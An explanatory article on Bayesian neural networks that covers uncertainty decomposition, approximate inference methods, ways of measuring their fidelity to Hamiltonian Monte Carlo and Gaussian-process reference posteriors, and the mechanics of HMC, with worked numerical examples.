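# Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and infinite-width Gaussian process limits as reference posteriors for judging neural network uncertainty

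## Bayesian neural networks and why their approximations need a reference

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fixed value for each. The weights are the adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that determine how a network turns an input into an output. Ordinary training searches for one good setting of the weights and uses it to make predictions. The Bayesian approach averages the predictions of all settings, weighting each by how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. When plausible settings disagree, the averaged prediction becomes less confident. The main attraction of the approach is that this warns users when the data do not settle the answer. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) traces the idea to work by David MacKay and Radford Neal in the 1990s.

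The exact average can be computed only for the simplest networks, so people use approximations that need less computation. To find out how good these are, researchers also compute a few posteriors as exactly as they can, either with a very large amount of computation or in a special mathematical limit, and compare the approximations with them.

### From prior to prediction

Write $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the training data, a set of inputs $x$ with their outputs $y$. The prior $p(w)$ expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive; the usual choice is an independent Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability of the observed outputs if the weights were $w$. For regression it is typically a Gaussian around the network's output, and for classification it comes from the class probabilities that the network computes.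 Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D\mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}$$

A prediction for a new input $x$ averages over this posterior, and the result is the posterior predictive distribution, which some papers call the Bayesian model average:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_i)$$

The sum on the right works if the $w_i$ are samples from the posterior, but such samples are hard to get. The numerator of Bayes' rule is easy to evaluate at any one setting of the weights. With a Gaussian prior, its negative logarithm is the usual training loss plus a penalty on large weights, so a conventionally trained network sits near a peak of the posterior. But the integrals run over millions of dimensions and have no closed form, and finding one peak gives little information about how much probability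 lies elsewhere.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Suppose the posterior predictive distribution gives a photograph a 50% chance of showing a cat. Every plausible network might put the chance at 50% because the picture is blurry. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. Alternatively, half of the plausible networks might be certain that the picture shows a cat and the other half certain that it doesn't, because the training set had nothing like it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to settle on one function. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) helped make the distinction standard in deep learning.

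Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, write the split with the entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$\underbrace{H[p(y\mid x,D)]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\,H[p(y\mid x,w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;w)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_w$ averages over the posterior, and the mutual information $I(y;w)$ measures how much learning the output would tell us about the weights. Both cat photographs have a total uncertainty of $\ln 2\approx0.69$, which is entirely aleatoric for the blurred one and entirely epistemic for the one of the unfamiliar animal. For regression, the total variance is likewise the average noise variance plus the variance of the network's output across the posterior.

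More data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although many authors define it as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All training data are at input 0, where the labels are coin flips, while the label at input 1 equals a hidden bit. The training data contain no information about that bit, so the epistemic term at input 1 stays at $\ln 2$ however much of it is collected, yet a single label from input 1 would reduce the term to zero. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues more broadly that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are made to cover too many distinct quantities. For judging approximations, it is enough to define epistemic uncertainty more narrowly as the variation of predictions across the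 posterior, regardless of what might reduce it.

### Weight space and function space

The posterior is a distribution over weights, but a user sees the function the weights compute, and many weight settings compute the same function. In a network with one hidden layer, swapping two hidden units along with their connections does not change the output. Fifty hidden units therefore give $50!$, or about $3\times10^{64}$, equivalent orderings. If the units are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out also leaves the function unchanged.

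Uncertainty about weights need not mean uncertainty about predictions. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) considers a posterior spread evenly over all the orderings of one network's hidden units. The weights have a large variance, but the prediction has none. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, a linear network $f(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_{1,m}w_{2,m}x$ that uses $2M$ weights to express a single slope. Even when the slope is known exactly, each weight keeps almost all of its prior variance if $M$ is large, so inspecting the weights one at a time would suggest that the data had provided almost no information.

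For this reason, comparisons with a reference usually use predictions (function space). An approximation can cover only one of the $50!$ orderings without making its predictions worse. It can also seem accurate when each weight is checked separately and still get the predictions badly wrong, as the two-weight example below illustrates.

### The approximations

Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior $p$ with a Gaussian $q$ in which all weights are independent. It chooses the means and variances that minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to $p$, which measures their mismatch as the average of $\ln(q/p)$ under $q$.

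The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian around a trained network's weights, narrow in directions where the loss curves sharply and wide where it is flat. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, found that with the standard version that tunes its prior on the training data, rescaling a ReLU network's weights changes the reported uncertainty even when the network's function stays identical.

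SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) also fits a Gaussian, but to the weight settings that ordinary gradient training passes through. Monte Carlo dropout randomly deletes units during training and continues to do so at prediction time. Averaging the predictions over several random deletions approximates the average over the posterior.

Stochastic-gradient MCMC (Markov chain Monte Carlo) adds noise to the training steps so that the weights move around the posterior instead of settling at a peak. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) say the usual versions are biased because they estimate gradients from small batches of data and omit the accept-or-reject step that would correct the errors.

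Finally, a deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starts and averages their predictions. This procedure is not defined in terms of a posterior. Rügamer shows that the ensemble and the posterior have the same form in one special case, a network of exactly the right size with unlimited data. In a setting closer to practice, where each member fits a fixed training set exactly, Young proves that the disagreement between members is noise left over from their random starts, and that its size depends on a setting of the training procedure.

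### A posterior with a known answer

Two weights are enough to see what a reference reveals. Take the model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with no hidden layer. Give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 10, and make one measurement at the input $(1,1)$ with noise variance $1/0.9$. The measurement carries information about the sum $w_1+w_2$ and none about the difference. In this model the posterior is exactly Gaussian, and its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, is the prior's precision plus that of the data:

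$$0.1\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+0.9\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Inverting it gives the covariance:

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{1-0.81}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}5.26&-4.74\\-4.74&5.26\end{pmatrix}$$

Each weight has a true variance of 5.26, and the two are strongly anticorrelated: if $w_1$ is larger than expected, $w_2$ is probably smaller.

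The mean-field Gaussian has variances $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ and no correlation. Up to a constant, its KL divergence is $\tfrac12(\psi_1+\psi_2-\ln\psi_1-\ln\psi_2)$, which is smallest at $\psi_1=\psi_2=1$. The best mean-field fit therefore has a variance of 1, while the true variance is 5.26. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, show that for Gaussian posteriors in general, the fitted variance is one over the matching diagonal entry of the precision matrix and never exceeds the true variance. The fitted variance is the variance a weight would have if all the others were held fixed, whereas the user wants its variance when the others are uncertain too.

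The effect on predictions depends on the input.

| Variance of | Prior | Exact posterior | Mean-field fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| one weight | 10 | 5.26 | 1 |
| the output at $(1,1)$ | 20 | 1.05 | 2 |
| the output at $(1,-1)$ | 20 | 20 | 2 |

The data give no information about the output at $(1,-1)$, so the exact posterior keeps the full prior variance of 20 there, while the mean-field fit understates the variance by a factor of ten. At $(1,1)$, where the measurement was made, the same fit overstates the variance by a factor of about two. A test set with inputs near $(1,1)$ would reveal only this overestimate, which is the harmless error.

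No other choice of the two variances fixes this. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that when the true posterior has correlations, an approximation without them can match at most one of the variances, the diagonal precisions, or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures overall spread. Matching each here would require variances of 5.26, 1 and 2.29 respectively. For any common variance $v$, the fit gives both outputs in the table a variance of $2v$, so it cannot match both 1.05 and 20.

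The fitting objective also gives little warning that the uncertainty is wrong. Margossian and Saul show that for a Gaussian posterior in which every pair of weights has correlation 0.9, the mismatch per weight goes to zero as the number of weights grows, while each estimated variance falls to a tenth of its true value.

A Laplace approximation with the full curvature matrix would be exact in this toy problem, because the posterior is Gaussian. Keeping only the diagonal of that matrix, as is common for large networks, would give 1 again. Posteriors of real networks are not Gaussian, so inverting a matrix does not give the right answer.

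### Why good scores are not enough

Researchers usually judge an approximation by its score on held-out data. Besides accuracy, they report the test log-likelihood, the average log probability the model assigns to the true outputs, and calibration, meaning whether events predicted with 70% confidence, for example, happen 70% of the time. These are sensible ways to choose a predictor, but they do not measure fidelity, which is how close the approximation is to the posterior.

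Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, built an example in which an approximation scores better than the true posterior despite greatly underestimating uncertainty. They trained small networks on points from a smooth cubic curve, leaving out all inputs between −1 and 1, and used a long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run as ground truth. The true posterior had high uncertainty in the gap, as it should. Probabilistic backpropagation, another approximation that takes little compute, had the same average prediction but far too little uncertainty. On test points spread over the whole range, including the gap, the approximation scored −0.25 and the ground truth −0.42, where higher is better. The approximation's unwarranted confidence improved its score because the curve happened to have no unexpected features in the gap.

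Calibration can mislead in a similar way. On a second dataset, designed so that the prior suited the data, Yao and colleagues counted how many test outputs fell inside each method's 95% prediction intervals. The ground truth and a stochastic-gradient version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo both covered 86% of them, but the latter's intervals were on average 46% wider. In an extreme case, a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated without using any information about that day's weather.

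A score depends both on how well the model and its prior suit the problem and on how accurately the approximation computes what that model implies. If the model is badly chosen, a bad approximation can score better than the exact answer because the two errors may cancel. Scores also depend only on the averaged prediction. The blurred photograph and the unfamiliar animal both got 50%, so they get the same score whatever the label turns out to be, though an exact posterior would distinguish them. Test sets also have few points where epistemic uncertainty matters most, so they provide little information there.

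If an approximation predicts better than the exact posterior, someone who only wants predictions can reasonably prefer it. But its success is partly due to its errors, so there is little reason to expect that success to carry over to another dataset or to inputs far from the test set. As late as 2021, Izmailov and colleagues knew of no direct comparison of the popular approximation methods with the true posterior on practical networks and datasets.

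Checking an approximate posterior requires a trusted one to compare it with, and two serve as references. The first is a set of samples drawn by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an algorithm that explores the weights of a finite network by simulating a moving particle. The samples approach the exact posterior as the run gets longer, but any actual run is finite, so they remain approximate. The second is the posterior of the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), the distribution over functions that a network with random weights approaches as its layers grow infinitely wide. For regression with Gaussian noise, this posterior has an exact formula, but it describes an infinitely wide network rather than one that can be built.

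## How closeness to a reference posterior is measured

Most comparisons of an approximation with a reference posterior measure the distance between their predictions at each test input separately. This takes little compute and works for every method, since all of them produce predictions, but it omits some of the information in the posterior.

### Distances between predictions

For classification, Izmailov and colleagues use two measures. Let $\hat p(j\mid x_i)$ be the probability of class $j$ under the reference for test input $x_i$, let $p(j\mid x_i)$ be the same under the approximation, and let $n$ be the number of test inputs. Agreement is the share of inputs on which both have the same most likely class:

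$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_j \hat p(j\mid x_i)=\arg\max_j p(j\mid x_i)\Big]$$

Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between the probabilities, averaged over inputs:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac12\sum_j\big|\hat p(j\mid x_i)-p(j\mid x_i)\big|$$

It runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions that share no class.

Suppose that for one image the reference gives three classes the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and an approximation gives (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Both favour the first class, so agreement is perfect, but the total variation is $\tfrac12(0.2+0.15+0.05)=0.2$. The first class has a 30% chance of being wrong under the reference and 10% under the approximation, and agreement does not measure this error in confidence. Agreement can also exaggerate small differences. The predictions (0.41, 0.40, 0.19) and (0.40, 0.41, 0.19) have a total variation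 of only 0.01, yet they count as a disagreement because their top classes differ.

Neither measure has a natural threshold for how close is close enough. Each HMC run produces a finite number of samples, so two runs differ a little, and an approximation can't be expected to match one run more closely than another HMC run does.

Total variation has no sign, so it can't be used to tell whether an approximation is too confident or too cautious, but predictive entropy can. In the example, the entropy is 0.80 for the reference and 0.39 for the approximation, so the approximation is overconfident. Izmailov and colleagues plot histograms of this entropy over the whole test set, one for HMC and one for each method that needs less computation. A histogram doesn't record which input each prediction belongs to, so a method could reproduce HMC's histogram exactly while being confident about the wrong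 images.

Regression needs something else, because two narrow bell curves that barely overlap have a total variation near 1 whether their centres are one unit apart or a hundred. The Wasserstein distance takes the size of the gap into account. If probability were sand, it would be the smallest average distance over which one would have to carry the sand to turn one distribution into the other. For a single numerical output and $S$ samples from each distribution, one sorts both lists and averages the gaps between matching entries:

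$$W_1=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big|\hat y_{(s)}-y_{(s)}\big|$$

It therefore requires only samples. A 2021 competition on fidelity to HMC collected predictions in this form. Its guide for entrants, *Getting Started*, specifies 1,000 samples from the predictive distribution at every regression test input.

A common variant, $W_2$, averages squared distances and then takes the square root. For two Gaussians, $W_2^2=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. In the two-weight example above, the exact posterior and the mean-field fit have the same means, so $W_2$ is the absolute difference between their standard deviations. At $(1,-1)$, where the fit badly understates the uncertainty, the distance is $\sqrt{20}-\sqrt2\approx3.06$. At $(1,1)$, where the fit mildly overstates the uncertainty, the distance is 0.39.

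Staber and Da Veiga (2022) compared regression methods with a reference posterior, using measures that apply to both weights and functions. One of these, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), turns each sample into a list of features and compares the average features of the method's samples with those of the reference samples. Another, the kernelized Stein discrepancy, uses the slope of the log posterior density, which doesn't require computing the intractable integral in Bayes' rule. They found that some algorithms that predicted very well gave uncertainty estimates that were far off.

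### Gaps in the data, and scores that miss them

Ordinary test sets have few inputs far from the training data, so some comparisons deliberately leave a gap in the training data and examine the uncertainty inside it. Yao and colleagues did this in their cubic-curve example, which was part of a larger study of whether the usual scores can distinguish good posterior approximations from poor ones.

The comparison covered ten methods on four synthetic problems, two of regression with one input and two of classification with two inputs. With so few inputs, the whole predictive distribution can be plotted. The reference was an HMC run of 50,000 iterations. Every method used the same small networks, the same Gaussian prior and the true noise level, so differences in the results come mainly from the inference procedure. The prior suited the data in one regression problem and one classification problem,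 and allowed for more variation than the data had in the other two.

Where the prior was too flexible, the scores failed. On the classification problem of this kind, a variational method that allows structured correlations between weights was less uncertain than the reference but had an identical test log-likelihood. Where the prior suited the data, the scores were more informative but still unreliable. The regression results include these:

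| Method | Root-mean-square error | Test log-likelihood | Coverage of 95% intervals | Mean interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (reference) | 0.85 | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 1.18 | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 0.86 | −3.60 | 75% | 1.37 |
| Ensemble | 0.90 | −6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |
| Black-box α-divergence | 1.86 | −5.41 | 78% | 6.57 |

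Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, a simple form of stochastic-gradient MCMC, has almost the same error as HMC, but its intervals are too narrow. Stochastic-gradient HMC has a better log-likelihood than the HMC reference. The α-divergence method, a relative of variational inference, has a better log-likelihood than the ensemble, although the ensemble is closer to HMC in each of the other three columns.

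Yao and colleagues judged closeness to the reference posterior largely by looking at plots, and their problems were tiny, so the study can't be used to estimate how often good scores accompany a poor approximation on real data.

### What matching predictions leaves open

A distribution over weights determines a distribution over functions, which determines the joint prediction for any group of inputs. The joint prediction then determines the separate prediction for each input, but none of these steps can be reversed.

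Because many weight settings compute the same function, different weight posteriors can make identical predictions for every input. Similarly, Izmailov and colleagues found that separate HMC runs on large networks agreed closely on most predictions, while some individual weights behaved differently from run to run. Such differences are harmless if only predictions matter. Two weight posteriors that imply the same distribution over functions will also make the same predictions after any further data, if the updating is exact.

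Matching the predictions for each input separately is a weaker condition, and it can lose important information. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two coins. One is known to be fair. The other is a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. For a single flip, both predictions are 50% heads. For two flips, the fair coin gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 25%, while the trick coin gives 50% to two heads and 50% to two tails. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should flip the trick coin first, then keep flipping it if it lands heads and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails, but they couldn't work this out from the single-flip predictions.

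A Bayesian neural network makes a joint prediction for $\tau$ inputs by multiplying the label probabilities within each sampled network and only then averaging over networks:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_\tau\mid x_1,\dots,x_\tau,D)\approx\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}p(y_t\mid x_t,w_m)$$

Averaging the probabilities before multiplying them would treat the labels as independent. For ten heads from the trick coin, the correct joint prediction gives a probability of 1/2, while the independent one gives 1/1,024.

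The Neural Testbed is a benchmark for predictions of this kind. It draws a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units, uses it to label two-dimensional points, and trains each method on 1 to 1,000 of these points. The loss is the average log ratio of the test labels' probability under the true network to their probability under the method. For single inputs, seven tuned methods had nearly equal losses, between 0.122 and 0.130. For ten inputs jointly, the losses ranged from 0.947 for a stochastic-gradient MCMC method to 1.375 for a mean-field variational one. A plain deep ensemble scored 1.356, hardly better than a single network at 1.367.

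This loss measures distance from the truth rather than from the posterior, but in the Testbed the two are linked. The problems come from a known distribution over networks, so that distribution is the correct prior, and exact Bayesian inference has the lowest expected loss. Any other method's expected excess over this minimum is the KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive distribution to the method's own. The Testbed therefore ranks methods by their closeness to the posterior, but it cannot show how far the best method is from the posterior, because nobody can compute the minimum.

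Osband and colleagues also used most of these methods to choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. The reward a method missed correlated strongly with its joint loss but not significantly with its single-input loss. Joint tests need care in high dimensions, where ten random inputs are largely unrelated, so their labels are close to independent. With 100-dimensional inputs, *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) clearly separated the methods by drawing each group of test inputs repeatedly from two points.

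### Tests that need no reference

For most networks of practical size, nobody has a reference posterior, but one can still check whether a method updates its predictions as a Bayesian would.

Exact Bayesian predictions have the martingale property: the current prediction equals the average of the predictions one expects to hold after seeing more data. If a forecaster expects to put the chance of rain at 60% tomorrow, on average over whatever tomorrow's data may be, the forecast today should already be 60%. In symbols, for a future observation $z$,

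$$p(y\mid x,D)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid D)}\big[p(y\mid x,D\cup\{z\})\big]$$

The test consists of drawing an observation $z$ from the model's own predictions, updating the model on $z$, recording the new prediction, and repeating this many times. It requires no new data because the model generates $z$.

Mean-field inference fails this test in the two-weight example. The fit gives the output at $(1,-1)$ a variance of 2. If the next measurement is at that input, with the same noise as before, refitting gives a variance of 1.05 whatever the result. The refitted mean depends on the result, and its variance across the results that the current fit predicts is 2.79. Averaged over those results, the refitted prediction therefore has a variance of $1.05+2.79=3.84$, almost double the current 2. For the exact posterior, the same sum is $1.05+18.95=20$, which equals its current variance. The test shows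 that the mean-field answer is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the correct variance is 20.

Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, applied checks of this sort to variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, on synthetic regression and real image classification. Exact updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or several. The approximations updated inconsistently and forgot old data when data arrived in sequence. They also violated predictive coherence, behaving as if they had received new data when they hadn't. Pituk and colleagues advise particular care in active and continual learning, where a model is updated repeatedly.

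In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a general measure. Each imaginary update moves the prediction. Their incoherence ratio divides the squared size of the average movement by the variance of the movements around that average, using MMD to measure distance. The ratio is zero for a coherent method. A companion test stops once the evidence against coherence is decisive, while keeping the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level.

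On eight tabular datasets, the ratio was indistinguishable from zero for exact methods, and the test never rejected them. Accuracy did not predict coherence. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from whole tables, had the best log-likelihood on seven of the eight datasets, but on every classification dataset its ratio was at least about ten times that of a Laplace approximation with full covariance.

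Reason and colleagues then tested whether incoherence affects decisions. Two standard formulas for choosing which data to collect next are equivalent for a coherent model. On 1,000 problems modelled on the Neural Testbed, eight approximate models made different choices under the two formulas in 26% to 80% of decisions, while exact Bayes always made the same choice under both. Models with a higher ratio had more distorted objectives, but the harm from a changed choice varied with the model's accuracy, not with the ratio.

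A failed test is evidence that a method isn't performing exact Bayesian updating. The test requires many refits, but it can be run on networks far too large for HMC. A pass shows much less, because exact inference with the wrong prior is coherent, and so is a forecaster who ignores all data and always predicts 50%. A pass also applies only to the updates tested. In coin-flip experiments with language models, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that the models mostly satisfied the martingale property over short runs of imagined data and clearly violated it over longer ones.

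Less incoherence also does not always mean a closer match to the exact posterior. In one experiment, Reason and colleagues compared an exact Gaussian process with an approximation that summarised the data through a limited number of points. When there were few points, keeping them fixed during an update was more coherent than choosing them again, but it did not bring the updated predictions any closer to those of the exact process.

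## How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples a network's weights

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo began in physics under the name hybrid Monte Carlo. Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth created it in 1987 by combining two ways of simulating molecules, one that moves them at random and one that follows Newton's laws. They applied it to quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force between quarks. Radford Neal brought the algorithm to neural networks. Earlier work had replaced the posterior with a Gaussian, but his *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* (1992) showed that sampling could approximate the true predictive distribution as closely as one liked. His doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1994), reported that the algorithm worked better than methods based on simple random walks, and that large networks gave good results on small datasets.

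A random-walk sampler adds a small random change to the current weights and compares the posterior density before and after. If the density has risen, it accepts the change. If the density has fallen to, say, 30% of its old value, it accepts with probability 0.3 and otherwise keeps the current weights. The decision depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so the intractable integral in Bayes' rule cancels. The resulting sequence of weight settings, called a chain, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. But the chain explores slowly because random changes mostly undo one another. After $n$ changes, it has typically moved only $\sqrt n$ times as far as after one. HMC instead makes many small moves in a consistent direction before it decides whether to accept the result.

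### One iteration of the algorithm

HMC treats the weights $w$ as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is the potential energy,

$$U(w)=-\ln p(D\mid w)-\ln p(w)$$

This is the negative log posterior up to a constant, in other words the penalised training loss. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, suggests picturing a frictionless puck sliding over the surface. The puck needs a momentum, so the algorithm introduces an artificial variable $r_i$ for every weight. The Hamiltonian is the total energy, potential plus kinetic:

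$$H(w,r)=U(w)+\tfrac12\sum_i r_i^2$$

The density proportional to $e^{-H}$ is the posterior over $w$ multiplied by an independent standard Gaussian over $r$. If we sample positions $w$ and momenta $r$ from this joint density and discard the momenta, the remaining positions are samples from the posterior.

Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a fresh momentum from the standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate the particle's motion for $L$ small time steps of size $\varepsilon$.
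3. Accept the end point with probability $\min\big(1,\,e^{H_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{new}}}\big)$. After a rejection, keep the old weights and count them again.

The motion in step 2 follows Hamilton's equations, $dw/dt=r$ and $dr/dt=-\nabla U(w)$. Exact motion would conserve the total energy and the algorithm would accept every proposal. A computer has to approximate it, and the usual method is the leapfrog scheme, which makes half a step in momentum, a full step in position and another half step in momentum:

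$$r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\varepsilon r,\qquad r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$$

For a single weight with a standard normal posterior, $U(w)=w^2/2$ and the gradient is $w$. Suppose the weight starts at position 1 with momentum 0, and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The first half step gives a momentum of $0-0.25\times1=-0.25$. The position becomes $1+0.5\times(-0.25)=0.875$. The last half step gives a momentum of $-0.25-0.25\times0.875\approx-0.469$. The algorithm accepts the move because the energy has fallen from 0.5 to $0.875^2/2+0.469^2/2\approx0.4927$. The exact motion would have ended at position 0.878 and momentum −0.479, with the energy still at 0.5.

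Step 1 must draw fresh momentum because otherwise the particle's total energy would stay the same throughout. The particle could then never reach a point where $U$ exceeds that total, and the chain would miss part of the posterior.

### Exact in the limit, with no promise about a finite run

Leapfrog errors do not bias the samples, because the accept-reject step compensates for them. In the example, the reverse trip starts at position 0.875 with momentum +0.469 and ends at position 1 with momentum 0. This raises the energy by 0.0073, so the algorithm accepts the trip with probability $e^{-0.0073}\approx0.993$. The joint density is higher at the start of the trip than at its end by the inverse factor, $e^{0.0073}$. The algorithm therefore moves between the two points equally often in each direction, a condition known as detailed balance.

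The argument relies on the leapfrog scheme being reversible and preserving volume. Reversible means that flipping the momentum and running the same steps again leads back to the start. The scheme preserves volume because each of its three parts shifts either the weights or the momentum by an amount that depends only on the other. A scheme that changed volume would need an extra correction, which could be infeasible to compute for a large network.

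Detailed balance implies that if the current weights are a draw from the posterior, the next ones are too. If the chain can also reach every region from every other, averages over it converge to posterior averages as the run gets longer. This property is called asymptotic exactness. It does not tell us how long the run must be. The chain normally starts from weights that are not a draw from the posterior, so its early samples depend on where it started.

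A finite HMC run can miss much of the posterior. Suppose that a posterior over one weight has two equally probable valleys in $U$, separated by a ridge 20 units high. A particle at the bottom of one valley crosses only if its kinetic energy exceeds 20, which requires a momentum above 6.3 in absolute value. A draw from a standard Gaussian is that large about once in four billion times. Any realistic run would therefore stay in one valley and miss half of the posterior, while accepting nearly all its proposals. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*, a 2026 review, classes HMC as a local sampler because it explores a single valley efficiently but is unreliable at jumping between valleys. Because a network has so many weights, there may be a path around a ridge, but no theorem guarantees that a chain will find it in the time available.

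Several runs from different starting points can expose the problem, but as Neal warns, pooling the runs does not solve it. If each run stays in one valley, the starting points determine how many samples come from each valley, regardless of the valleys' true probabilities.

### How far to travel

The trajectory length, $\tau=L\varepsilon$, decides how different each proposal is from the last sample. For a Gaussian posterior the best value has an exact formula. Let a weight have standard deviation $\alpha$, so that $U(w)=w^2/2\alpha^2$. Hamilton's equations become $dw/dt=r$ and $dr/dt=-w/\alpha^2$, the equations of a mass on a spring. From position $w_0$ and momentum $r_0$ the solution is

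$$w(t)=w_0\cos(t/\alpha)+\alpha r_0\sin(t/\alpha)$$

The particle returns to its start after a time of $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of that time, at $\tau=\pi\alpha/2$, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so $w=\alpha r_0$, which doesn't depend on the old position. Since $r_0$ is a fresh standard Gaussian draw, the new position is an exact, independent sample from the posterior. In phase space, the plane with position on one axis and momentum on the other, the particle has made a quarter turn, and the old position now determines only the momentum.

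A longer trajectory is worse because the particle is at $-w_0$ after half a turn and back at $w_0$ after a full turn. A chain with $\tau=2\pi\alpha$ would therefore never leave its starting point. Neal recommends varying the step size or the number of steps at random to avoid such cycles. The no-U-turn sampler, a widely used variant, sets the number of steps automatically by stopping when the path begins to double back.

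Izmailov and colleagues applied the quarter-turn rule to networks, using the prior's standard deviation as $\alpha$. A network's posterior is not Gaussian, but they argued that in large networks the prior largely sets the posterior's scale. Their samples supported this argument, since most weights had a posterior standard deviation close to the prior's. The rule requires many leapfrog steps. In a small synthetic regression with a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the trajectory length was 0.157, so with a step size of $10^{-5}$ each iteration took $0.157/10^{-5}\approx15{,}700$ steps.

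Short trajectories can require even more computation overall. Mohan and Scaife (2024), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification*, sampled a network of 232,444 weights with the same prior width, using 50 leapfrog steps of size $10^{-4}$. The chain accepted 97.6% of its proposals, but each trajectory had a length of 0.005, about 3% of a quarter turn. For a weight whose posterior is as wide as its prior, the solution above gives a correlation of $\cos(0.05)\approx0.9988$ between consecutive samples. Mohan and Scaife kept one sample in 1,000, and the correlation between kept samples for such a weight would still be about 0.29. Those 1,000 iterations take 50,000 leapfrog steps, while a quarter turn at the same step size takes 1,571 and would leave no correlation. Weights that the data constrain more tightly decorrelate faster, so this is the slow end of the range,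 but it shows why a high acceptance rate is poor evidence that a chain is exploring the posterior.

### Step size, smooth activations and full-batch gradients

A smaller step follows the true motion more closely, so the algorithm accepts more proposals, but it also takes more gradients to cover the same distance. In a direction where the posterior has standard deviation $\sigma$, the leapfrog path diverges if the step size $\varepsilon$ exceeds $2\sigma$. Below this limit, the energy error typically stays bounded however long the trajectory is. In the worked example, the energy stays between 0.469 and 0.5 for any number of steps. The number of gradients needed depends roughly on the ratio of the posterior's largest width to its smallest, because the narrowest direction limits the step size and the widest determines how far the particle has to go.

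The number of weights also matters, because the energy error is a sum over all of them. Neal calculated that if the posterior consists of independent copies of the same few variables, the number of steps needed to reach a nearly independent sample grows in proportion to $d$ for a random walk and to $d^{1/4}$ for HMC, where $d$ is the number of weights. For a million weights, the number of steps grows by a factor of a million for a random walk and about 32 for HMC. In this idealised setting, the most efficient step size gives an acceptance rate of about 65%. On an image network, Izmailov and colleagues saw average acceptance drop from 72% to 22% when they made the step ten times larger.

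A step size that is too large can also keep the chain from sampling part of the posterior. The same step size may be stable where the run begins but unstable in a narrower region. If the chain entered that region, it would reject almost every proposal and stay there for a very long time. Over the long run, the chain must still spend the right proportion of its time in each region, so it must enter this one very rarely. A run of ordinary length may never enter it, and nothing in the output would reveal the problem.

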